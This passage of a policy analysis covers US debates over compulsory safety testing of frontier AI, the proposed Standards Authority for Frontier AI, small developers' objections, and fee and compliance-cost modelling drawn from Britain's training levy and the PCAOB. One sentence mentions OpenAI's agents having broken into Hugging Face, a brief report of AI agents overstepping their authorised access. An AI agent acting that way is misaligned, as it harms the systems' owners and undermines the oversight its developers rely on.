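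OpenAI's position has changed more. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. In 2025 it asked the White House for a voluntary partnership that would exempt developers from state laws. It has since proposed a blueprint for federal legislation, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national rules. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold.

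By then OpenAI had held back models that did not meet its safety standards. A company that already delays its releases has less to lose from a rule that requires delays, and it gains if competitors must wait as well. OpenAI may also have become more worried about its products after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Either motive could explain why the company now wants what it resisted two years earlier.

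At Google, Hassabis has given the strongest support, with his plan for a standards body. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in the same week as Amodei's essay that there was "no path forward without regulation".

These companies agree on the need for outside testing but differ on who should have the final word. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares three of their plans. Amodei wants a federal agency that has the power to block releases from the day it opens, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft. Hassabis wants an industry-funded body with federal oversight that starts with voluntary reviews. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies. A developer could publicly support all three plans and still spend years arguing over which one Congress should enact.

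### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to set up a standards body themselves. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that their talks grew out of Hassabis's July essay. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed the talks in mid-September, and two days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with the other two companies. Almost everything else known about the plan comes from anonymous sources.

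According to these people, the companies first wanted a body under federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. The draft then stalled, which *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body.

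The White House then told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If the administration meant this literally, Meta or Nvidia could keep the government out indefinitely by continuing to disagree. Congress set no such condition for the electricity companies, although much of that industry supported binding standards.

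The three companies decided to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and based it on FINRA, the brokers' regulator. It would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice
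- set qualifications for independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had the resources to test them thoroughly. The group had considered former officials from both parties for the top posts, including Condoleezza Rice as chair, though nobody had yet approached some of the candidates.

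SAFA would lack the features that make FINRA powerful. No law would require anyone to join, no agency would supervise it, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its standards. It would also lack the protection from antitrust suits that a statute could give. Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". The founders could avoid some of the antitrust risk by limiting SAFA to tests and reports, but then it could do little to slow a reckless developer.

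Neither Meta nor most open-source developers were expected to be in the first round of evaluations, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decided this, so Meta would then have to accept a threshold set by its competitors or refuse and look careless. That alone could explain much of Meta's opposition, whatever Zuckerberg thinks about AI risk.

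In early December it was still unclear whether SAFA had started work. Some of the companies' representatives hoped that the government would take part later, as it did with the NASD and NERC. Both were industry bodies for decades before the law compelled all the firms that mattered to follow their rules. But SAFA's founders represent a much smaller share of opinion in their industry than the supporters of those bodies did in theirs.

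### Meta, Nvidia and the open-weights letter

Zuckerberg has argued that AI companies already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating. This is the broadest objection from any of the large developers, because it would apply even to a cheap and fair programme. The argument is weakest for catastrophic harm to people who are not a developer's customers, as Tsoy's model of the chatbot market helps to show. Meta has still signed the White House Accord and joined the Frontier Model Forum, so it evidently objects to compulsion and to who runs a programme.

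Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said that they have no basis in science, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nvidia has two commercial reasons to resist safety rules. It sells the chips that developers use to train models, so a rule that slowed training could reduce its sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to block chip shipments to China and cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and a politician who accepts his case for safety rules may be more willing to accept his case for export controls.

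In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among the first 25 to sign a letter supporting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. Four days after that letter appeared, employees of leading AI companies organised another that asked the American government to support an international effort to slow frontier development. It drew more than 1,300 signatures.

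Microsoft signed the first letter, and its head of AI wants regulation. These positions are compatible, since a company can favour open models and also favour testing the most dangerous ones. Elon Musk's position is less clear. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, reportedly helped to stop the executive order on early access in May 2026, and then endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. He also suggested that competing companies test one another's models, which would create a shared programme with no central body and give every company a close look at its rivals' products.

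### The case made by small and open-source developers

The best-known critic of the large developers' motives is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Its co-founder Marc Andreessen made the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) with a comparison from the economics of regulation. When the United States banned alcohol, Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen accepted that some people sincerely fear AI, but he cast the heads of large AI companies as bootleggers who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. The firm prefers laws against harmful uses of AI to rules about how companies build models.

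Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, and many of them would be worth less if they had to pay for audits. The argument also has no bearing on whether a particular rule would reduce accidents, because a rule can protect both the public and the companies that lobbied for it.

Sacks argues that a large company selling one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, but that the same approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. If every model needed its own risk assessment, a firm with 50 small models would need 50 assessments, while a leading developer might need only a few. Axios similarly notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process.

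Cohere, a Canadian company that makes AI for businesses, objects to the leading companies' control over the rules. In September its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, and says the dispute is about who writes them, who can participate and whose interests they protect. Exempting small companies would not meet this objection, because a company too small to be covered by the rules is probably also too small to have a say in writing them, and will have to follow them if it grows.

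### The replies

Supporters of binding rules usually reply that small firms would be exempt. Anthropic's framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that exceed its limits on revenue or research spending. A start-up with $50 million each in revenue and research spending would have to grow roughly tenfold before the framework applied to it, however large its models were. Most of the custom models that Sacks describes must come from companies below those limits.

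In a post on X in August, Amodei argued that good rules would help challengers. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. Amodei wants stricter tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones, and a slowdown that applies only to the leaders, which would let other companies catch up.

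His argument depends on which developers the government's rules cover. A slowdown for the top three developers would help the fourth, but a long list of safety requirements for all four could hurt it more than the others. Many start-ups also build their products on the leading developers' models and would have to wait longer for new ones.

The exemptions also have critics among safety advocates, who have long warned that smaller models can be dangerous, especially if people can download them and remove the safeguards. If a small open model were found to help people make biological weapons, Congress would be under pressure to lower the threshold. Small developers therefore have reason to doubt that an exemption would last, although the current FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them.

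### A review process that small developers could not read

The dispute over secrecy concerns the government's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. The administration showed the framework to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to know the details.

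On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's efforts on AI but argues that the framework must be public. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which lean conservative, and Public Citizen, which usually supports much stricter regulation of business. They could agree because they were asking for openness, without taking a common position on how strict the reviews should be.

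The coalition warned that secrecy could entrench the most powerful companies. A developer that knows what reviewers look for can prepare its model, while others may waste money on the wrong tests or face an unexpected delay. The framework may affect small firms less than the coalition's letter suggests, because the administration planned to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Developers would still need to see the framework to check whether their models qualify.

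There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* says that a published framework could tell attackers what the reviewers check and what they miss. It adds that attackers would learn little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it and how long it takes. The government could therefore publish those facts and keep the contents of the tests secret, as Hassabis would.

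By 10 September the White House had not indicated when it might publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether a small developer would have had the same experience.

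### State laws and federal laws

A company that calls for federal rules may want them to supplement state laws or to override them. Trade groups such as NetChoice and TechNet have long asked Congress to override state AI laws, because their members would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Amodei said in August that six months earlier most of the industry had wanted Congress to block all state regulation, with no apparent federal rules to replace it.

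Advocacy groups have made a more moderate version of the request. In January, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) supported temporarily blocking state laws while Congress worked on a national framework. The risk is that Congress might never finish the framework and might come under pressure to extend the block. Developers would have no new federal duties in the meantime.

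The state laws matter more than they did a year ago. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Anthropic says Congress should override state laws only if it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the subjects the federal law covers. This condition is a useful test of any company's support for federal regulation, because a company that wants compulsion has no reason to give up the existing laws before the new one is in force.

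### Money in elections

AI companies and investors have also paid to influence who writes the law. Leading the Future, a political group founded in August 2025, said it raised $125 million that year. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group says it wants a single national framework. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

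Meta set aside $65 million for state elections, according to a *New York Times* report from February 2026. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These figures are from early in the election year, so the final totals may well be much higher. They suggest that opponents of strict state laws had far more money at that stage, although Public First Action had other donors.

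Brockman's role shows that it can be hard to assign a company to one side. He helped fund a campaign against the sponsor of a binding state law, and in a memo a year later he and Altman asked for shared limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind, or he may think only the federal government should make such rules. His donations and the memo are consistent with either explanation.

### Where the division lies

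The table sorts the objections by what might satisfy the people who make them:

| Objection | Who has made it | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will be careful enough without compulsion | Zuckerberg | Probably only a voluntary scheme |
| Small firms would find the rules too expensive | Sacks | Exemptions, or cheaper tests for smaller models |
| The largest developers would control the rules | Gomez, Ferguson and Karpf | A public supervisor, and seats for smaller firms |
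| Developers can't read the rules | The coalition of 28 organisations | Publication of the framework without the contents of the tests |

Only the first objection is to compulsion itself, though some people who complain about cost or control may privately share it. Huang doesn't fit neatly into the table because he disputes the danger, and someone who sees no danger would presumably find almost any rule too expensive.

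The main disagreement over whether to have a compulsory programme at all is among the large companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models that they keep on their own computers, and they want a common standards body. Meta could easily afford any of the proposed fees, but it and Nvidia have more to gain from open models and rapid growth, and both oppose such a body. Smaller developers such as Cohere are closer to Meta on this question, but because they fear being governed by competitors many times their size.

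Large companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, could read the secret framework, but most small developers could not. A government that wanted to reduce resistance could fix this quickly by publishing the rules and inviting small firms to comment. Meta and Nvidia would be harder to win over, and either could pay for years of lawsuits without help from a trade association.

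## How costs fall on large and small firms

Small developers say that safety rules would cost them too much, and supporters usually reply that small firms would be exempt. Both claims depend on which cost the speaker means. A member pays the programme an assessment, covers its own compliance costs and loses sales while it waits for test results. A government can set the assessment by formula, and the amount appears in the programme's accounts. The government has much less control over compliance costs and delay, and often doesn't know how large they are.

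### A programme with twelve members

Suppose a compulsory testing programme for AI developers has a budget of $200 million a year and twelve members. Three members spend $30 billion each a year on developing AI, four spend $3 billion each and five spend $200 million each. The figures are invented, though the number of members matches Thomas's estimate for an American body.

If the members split the budget equally, each would pay $16.7 million, which is 0.06% of a large firm's spending and 8.3% of a small firm's. If they paid in proportion to their spending, each would pay 0.19% of it. A large firm would owe about $58 million, a medium one $5.8 million and a small one $390,000.

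Now suppose that each member also spends $10 million a year on compliance, for example on safety staff, secure rooms for inspectors and an outside audit:

| Cost as a share of yearly AI spending | Large firm ($30bn) | Medium firm ($3bn) | Small firm ($0.2bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fee | 0.06% | 0.56% | 8.3% |
| Proportional fee | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Compliance cost of $10m | 0.03% | 0.33% | 5.0% |
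| Proportional fee plus compliance cost | 0.23% | 0.53% | 5.2% |

Even with a proportional fee, the programme costs the small firm about 23 times as large a share of its spending as it costs the large firm. Compliance makes up 96% of the small firm's cost, so waiving its fee would only reduce the total from 5.2% to 5.0% of its spending. The formula matters much more to the largest firms, which would each pay about $42 million more under a proportional fee than under an equal one. Similarly, in horse racing, the owner of the Kentucky Derby sued over the fee formula.

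Compliance costs are only partly fixed. A developer with ten models has more to test than a developer with one, but every member, however small, needs at least a safety plan, a security system and an audit.

Large firms may also be able to pass their costs on to customers. If the three largest developers all face extra costs of 0.23%, they can raise their prices slightly without losing customers to one another. A small firm that raised its prices to recover extra costs of 5.2% would probably lose customers to them, so it would have to accept lower profits or spend less on something else.

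Delay is harder to compare between firms. Several of the American proposals set a 30-day wait, during which the small firm in the example spends about $16 million and the large one about $2.5 billion. Both sums are 8% of a year's spending, but the large firm still has older models to sell and other work for its staff, while the small firm may have only one product and limited money from investors. The company with the world's best model could also lose some of its lead, because its rivals have a month to catch up.

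The programme could spread compliance costs by giving every member a grant of $10 million. Its budget would rise to $320 million, and a proportional levy would take 0.31% from each member. The total cost to a small firm would fall from $10.4 million to about $620,000, while a large firm would pay about $25 million more than before. A flat grant is safer than refunding whatever members spend, because refunds would give them little reason to keep costs down. Britain once ran a much bigger scheme of levies and grants, but small firms in it complained that they were paying for the large ones.

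### Britain's training levy

In the early 1960s, British industry was short of skilled workers. A firm that trained an apprentice could lose him to a free-riding competitor that paid slightly more and trained nobody. Firms that expected to lose their apprentices therefore trained fewer.

Parliament responded with the Industrial Training Act of 1964, which let ministers set up a training board for each industry. Pettman (1970), in *The Industrial Training Act*, lists the Act's three aims: to ensure a supply of trained workers, to improve the quality of training, and to share its cost more evenly between firms. Each board charged employers a levy, usually a percentage of payroll, and paid grants to those that trained staff in ways it approved.

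A firm that trained nobody got nothing back from the levy, while one that trained heavily could get back far more than it had paid. In road transport, the trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that some firms could recover up to four times their levy, and firms with very large training programmes up to six times. The board did not intend to cover the whole cost of training, because it wanted managers to take an interest in how their firms used the money.

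If the levy was a board's only income, a firm that got back six times what it paid used up the payments of five other firms of the same size. That was fair if the five had been poaching trained workers. But many small firms lost out because they couldn't use what the board offered. A haulier with four drivers lost a quarter of his workforce whenever he sent one on a course, while a large company could spare a driver and employ a training officer to claim the grant. Some firms did such unusual work that the boards had no suitable training for them, a problem an MP raised in Parliament (Hansard, *Specialist firms training*).

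In 1969 the Liberal MP Jo Grimond asked the government to exempt small traders who "can receive no advantage" from the scheme (Hansard's *Small traders industrial training levy*). The minister replied that most boards had already exempted the smallest firms or reduced their levy. By July 1971 the government had approved further exemptions, but the complaints continued.

The government then planned to abolish the levies but changed its mind in 1972. According to Commercial Motor's *Reprieve for training levies but small firms exempt*, larger firms would continue to pay, up to 1% of payroll, and all small firms would be exempt. The road transport board already exempted firms with a payroll below £7,500 a year, enough for perhaps four or five workers at the time, and the government intended to raise this threshold.

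There was no settled definition of a small firm. In January 1973 an MP asked the minister to exempt every small firm, as a government inquiry, the Bolton Report, had recommended, and to say whether he would define one by its number of employees or its turnover (Hansard (1973)). UK Parliament's *Employment and Training Act 1973* (1973) left the definition to each industry. For example, UK Government's *Industrial Training Levy (Food, Drink and Tobacco) Order 1974* (1974) shows that the industry's training board had to propose an exemption for employers with few staff, and that the minister decided which employers should benefit. Even then, one MP called the first proposals from the board for shops and wholesalers "completely inflexible" (Hansard (1973)).

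The 1973 Act also exempted firms that already trained their workers adequately, whatever their size. The government appointed referees to hear disputes about these exemptions, according to Commercial Motor's *Levy cases considered* (1974). Before the exemption, the levy was a way to make firms that trained too little help pay for those that trained a lot. With the best trainers exempt, it became mainly a penalty on medium and large firms that neglected training.

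In the example AI programme, if the five small developers paid no levy, each of the three large ones would owe only $570,000 more. If the large developers were exempt instead, because they already tested their own models thoroughly, the other nine would have to pay the whole $200 million. Their rate would rise from 0.19% to 1.5%, and each medium firm would owe $46 million. A shared programme can therefore easily afford to exempt its smallest members from the levy, but not its largest ones, however good their safety work is.

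The training levy did not solve Britain's skills problem. Stringer (1986) notes that 22 years after the first Act, people still complained that the training system had failed to produce the skills the country needed. The government abolished most of the boards in the early 1980s. The construction industry kept its board, which charges the smallest builders nothing but still lets them claim grants. This answers Grimond better than exemption alone, because a small builder who can't afford training is still short of skills even if he pays no levy.

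### Who pays to oversee auditors

Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Until then, American audit firms reviewed one another's work, and each could choose its reviewer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an independent body under the SEC. Any firm that audits a company listed on an American stock exchange must now register with the PCAOB and accept its inspections.

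The PCAOB gets most of its money from the companies whose accounts the auditors check. *Literature Review of the PCAOB* (Lillywhite, Lyu and Zamani, 2017) found that listed companies and investment funds paid 89% of its income from 2011 to 2015. Brokers paid 10%, and audit firms paid only 1%.

Each company's share of the fee depends on its market value. In the first round, just under two-thirds of more than 8,500 companies owed $1,000 or less, while the largest 1,000 paid 87% of the total, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. Under a proportional fee, the three large developers in the example would also pay 87%, by coincidence. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* explains that companies worth $75 million or less and investment funds worth $500 million or less now generally pay nothing.

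The PCAOB's fee for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which companies pay $280.3 million and brokers the rest (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*). By law, the fee can't exceed what the PCAOB needs to cover its budget, and the SEC must approve both the fee and the budget every year, as it did for 2026 (SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026). This check matters in a compulsory programme because members can't leave if the budget grows too fast. The PCAOB's yearly spending rose from $29 million in 2003 to $250 million in 2015.

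When the first bills went out, the PCAOB's chairman, William McDonough, said that small companies need not worry about increased costs. He was right about the fee, but the law also required auditors to test companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. Lillywhite and colleagues cite a study that found audit fees were about 86% higher after the PCAOB's first standard for this work. The PCAOB later replaced the standard with a simpler one, and another study found that audit fees fell without a clear loss of quality. No change to the PCAOB's fee formula could have saved companies as much.

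When Congress extended the PCAOB's oversight to the auditors of brokers, the board proposed to charge only 640 of the country's 4,600 brokerages. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds duck audit firm fees* puts their fees at between $400 and $1.27 million a year. The other brokerages would pay nothing to the PCAOB, but for now they would still bear the cost of hiring an auditor registered with it.

### The small auditors that left

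*The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Many of these firms had only one or two such clients.

The PCAOB's fees can hardly explain why small audit firms left the market. A firm with fewer than 50 listed clients now pays $500 to apply, while one with more than 1,000 pays $390,000 (PCAOB's *Application Fees*). The annual fee is also $500 for most firms and $100,000 for the very largest (PCAOB's *Annual Fee*). But in 2003 a small firm needed over 100 hours just to complete the application. Partners at local and regional firms that left told researchers they expected more expensive liability insurance and closer scrutiny. For a firm with a single listed client, one year's fee from that client might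 not have covered the extra work.

Some small firms with no listed clients registered anyway, because they thought it would impress their other customers. Registration itself was evidently affordable for them, and they had no audits of listed companies for the PCAOB to inspect, so they gained a better reputation at little cost.

Researchers disagree about whether investors lost good auditors or bad ones. DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided reviews by other auditors or broken PCAOB rules, and had worse results when they were reviewed. The auditors who replaced them were also more likely to warn that a client might go out of business. DeFond and Lennox conclude that the prospect of inspection drove out weak firms and improved auditing.

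Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, instead measured how far companies' profits depended on managers' accounting judgements and how often companies later had to correct their accounts. On these measures, the firms that left were no worse than the small firms that took over their clients. Both results can be true. An auditor may issue warnings more readily because it is more careful or because it fears the new inspectors, and in the second case the accounts need not improve. The record of avoided reviews is still fairly strong evidence that many of the firms that left did not want their work checked.

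The departures also affected the firms that remained. Small audit firms merged with one another or sold themselves to larger ones, and some critics worried that the biggest firms would become able to raise prices. The loss from departures after 2010 was probably small. *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets* reports that the number of registered firms fell sharply after that year, but most of those that left had done little work for listed companies.

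The AI industry has far fewer firms. If the five small developers in the example left, the industry would lose less than 1% of its spending but five of its twelve competitors. An observer also couldn't tell whether those five had been careless or just small without test results from before they left.

### Why mid-sized firms can pay the most

In the American economy as a whole, regulation does not weigh most heavily on the smallest firms. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely they relate to government rules. It combined these ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance.

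Firms spent an average of 1.3% of their wage bill on compliance under the strictest definition and 3.3% under a broad one that included taxes. Firms with about 500 employees spent a share 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. If the smallest firms spent 1% of their wage bill on compliance, the mid-sized ones would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%.

Two causes fit the data. Many rules exempt small firms or ask less of them, so the relative burden rises as a firm outgrows its exemptions. Beyond a certain size, a firm can hire specialists to handle compliance for the whole company, and the relative burden falls again. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that the pattern arose because inspectors were more lenient with firms of a particular size.

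The example shows the same pattern if the programme exempts its five small members completely. The medium firms then pay 0.53% of their spending and the large firms 0.23%. An exemption therefore moves the heaviest burden to the smallest firms that are still covered.

The study counts the wages of a firm's own employees and, in one version, their equipment. It leaves out outside lawyers and auditors, the initial effort of learning the rules, and profits lost to delay, all of which matter in AI. In the surveys that Trebbi and colleagues cite, outside advice made up only 2.8% of compliance spending in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing, but its share would probably be much larger in a programme built around independent audits. The data also can't show how many firms never started because of regulation. The number of employees is a poor measure of an AI developer's size, since a firm with a few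 hundred people can spend billions of dollars on computing.

### What an AI audit might cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that an outside check would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission was thinking of products such as software that sorts job applications, so the percentage can't sensibly be applied to a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

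Running standard tests can be cheap. In 2025 a team led by researchers at Princeton University spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine sets of tests, in more than 21,000 runs. Staff are likely to cost much more. Ten auditors who each cost $300,000 a year would cost $3 million a year, before any computing or laboratory work. For comparison, the PCAOB spent about $153,000 on registration and inspection in 2015 for each company audit it examined.

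An AI audit could involve far more than a set of tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its management and the models it uses only internally. Auditors would look again after major releases and serious incidents, and software would monitor the systems that change fastest. Much of this work would be similar for small and large developers.

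They define four levels of assurance, and would start with the first for frontier developers in general and aim for the second at the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible, so any estimate of their cost would be speculative.

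The $10 million in the example is therefore only a guess. If compliance instead cost $1 million a year, it would take 0.5% of the small firm's spending, which is probably bearable. At $50 million it would take 25%, and the firm might have to stop training its own models. The large firm would pay less than 0.2% of its spending in either case, so a regulator checking whether its programme was affordable would learn most from the accounts of the smallest members.

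### The FRONTIER Act's thresholds

The FRONTIER Act's three tiers limit costs by requiring less of smaller developers. The table gives the thresholds in the July 2026 version. Its last column shows which tier each firm in the example would fall into if it trained large enough models and met that tier's revenue test.

| Tier | Computing for one model | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Firms in the example |
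|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum | Five small firms ($0.6bn) |
| Middle | The same | More than $50m | At least $1bn | Four medium firms ($9bn) |
| Top | The same | More than $5bn | At least $10bn | Three large firms ($90bn) |

The yearly audit would therefore apply to the four medium firms and the three large ones, and only the large firms would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

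Suppose the middle tier's duties cost $10 million a year. A developer with enough revenue to qualify that has spent $990 million over 36 months pays none of this. If it spends another $10 million on training, it reaches the threshold, and the extra training effectively costs $20 million in the first year. The new duties then cost it about 3% of its yearly spending. If the top tier added another $10 million, that would be 0.3% of the yearly spending of a firm that had just entered it. The lower threshold is therefore more likely to change what companies do.

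A company just below a threshold might postpone a training run or license another company's model instead of building its own. In Europe, where many rules apply once a firm reaches a certain number of employees, studies cited by Trebbi and colleagues found unusually many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized ones. AI developers have less reason to stay small, because a company that expects to triple its spending within a year won't limit its growth to save $10 million. The threshold matters more to a company with steady sales and modest plans.

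The U.S. House text would prevent some ways of avoiding the thresholds. It counts the spending and revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer couldn't avoid the thresholds by splitting into several firms. It also checks the totals on the first day of every month, which makes it hard to stay under the thresholds by moving spending from one accounting year to the next.

The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer just below the $1 billion threshold could cross it by hiring more safety testers. Congress could exclude this spending, but companies might then describe ordinary development as evaluation. As a simple compromise, Congress could exclude only payments to independent testers and auditors, which are easier to verify.

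A company must pass both the revenue and the spending tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion of investors' money but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, even though it could easily pay for an audit and its models might be as dangerous as those of a company with millions of customers. The revenue test makes sense for firms that have no money, but it would also protect well-funded firms like this one.

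A developer that qualifies for a higher tier generally has 90 days to meet the new requirements, or longer when the law first takes effect. A large company with a compliance department could probably manage this, but a company entering the middle tier would have to write a plan, carry it out and find a qualified auditor at the same time. A one-year grace period would give that company more time, but it would also leave a fast-growing developer unaudited while it might release several models.

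Congress could also lower the cost for smaller developers by requiring them to have audits less often. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones every three years. A $10 million audit every three years would cost a developer an average of $3.3 million a year. This works less well for AI than for accounting, because a three-year-old audit would describe models the developer had long since replaced.

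### Small firms with dangerous models

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it would apply only to a handful of companies and leave smaller innovators free to build new technology (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). His description fits the top tier better than the lowest, which has no minimum firm size. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the training would cost about $140 million, which even the small firms in the example could just afford.

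Such a firm would have to report incidents but would not need a safety plan or an audit. A developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would have no duties under the Act. If better software halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in three years.

The bill requires officials to set the thresholds so that they include every developer whose work presents catastrophic risk, and to account for improvements in software and chips. Such improvements would usually be a reason to lower the thresholds, but officials would have no power to do so.

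The history of auditing shows that exempting small firms from a rule can leave out many of the cases the rule exists to catch. Congress exempted smaller companies from the requirement that an outside auditor test their internal controls. Carcello (2012) told a congressional committee that companies charged with accounting fraud tend to be relatively small, and argued against exempting more small companies. This doesn't prove that a given small company is more likely to commit fraud, because there are many more small companies than large ones.

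A threshold based on ability, like the one Hassabis proposes, would avoid this problem. Brundage and colleagues also define a frontier system by its ability, as one no more than a year behind the best, whatever its developer earns or spends. A small firm with such a system would have to pay for at least a basic audit.

The programme could make testing affordable for small developers by paying for it. If it tested the five small developers' models free of charge, at a cost of $2 million per firm, its budget would rise by $10 million. Under a proportional fee, each large developer would pay $2.9 million of this. The small firms would still have to prepare for the tests and wait for the results, but they would no longer need an exemption. Any developer whose model failed, large or small, would have to pay for the repairs or keep the model off the market.

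## Who gains from a compulsory programme

In the earlier cost example, a compulsory testing programme took 5.2% of a small developer's yearly spending and 0.23% of a large one's. The small firm could still come out ahead if it got more in return. A programme offers its members five main benefits, which go to firms of different sizes:

| Benefit | Who gains most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from another firm's accident | Large firms, in dollars | They have the most sales to lose |
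| Access to tests and expertise | Small firms | Large ones already have their own |
| Cover against large claims | Medium firms | They have a lot to lose but can't absorb a huge claim |
| Public trust | Careful firms that few customers know | Large ones already have a reputation |
| Protection from competition | Large firms | The rules cost their rivals more |

The first benefit, and the usual reason for having a programme, is protection from accidents at other developers. Suppose an accident at one developer would cost every other developer 10% of a year's sales, and the programme cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 5% to 3%. For a firm with sales of $30 billion, that is worth $60 million a year, a little less than the $68 million it pays in the cost example. For a firm with sales of $200 million, it is worth $400,000 a year, while the programme costs the firm $10.4 million.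 Even if an accident elsewhere would wipe out the small firm's sales for the year, the protection would be worth only $4 million a year, so the firm would need some other benefit to gain from the programme.

Tests and expertise could make up some of the difference. A common laboratory would partly duplicate the work of a large developer, which already employs people who can check whether a model helps with biological weapons, but a small developer may have nobody who can do this. The laboratory saves a small developer money only if the firm would otherwise have paid for such tests. If the firm had planned to skip them, it will experience the laboratory only as a delay.

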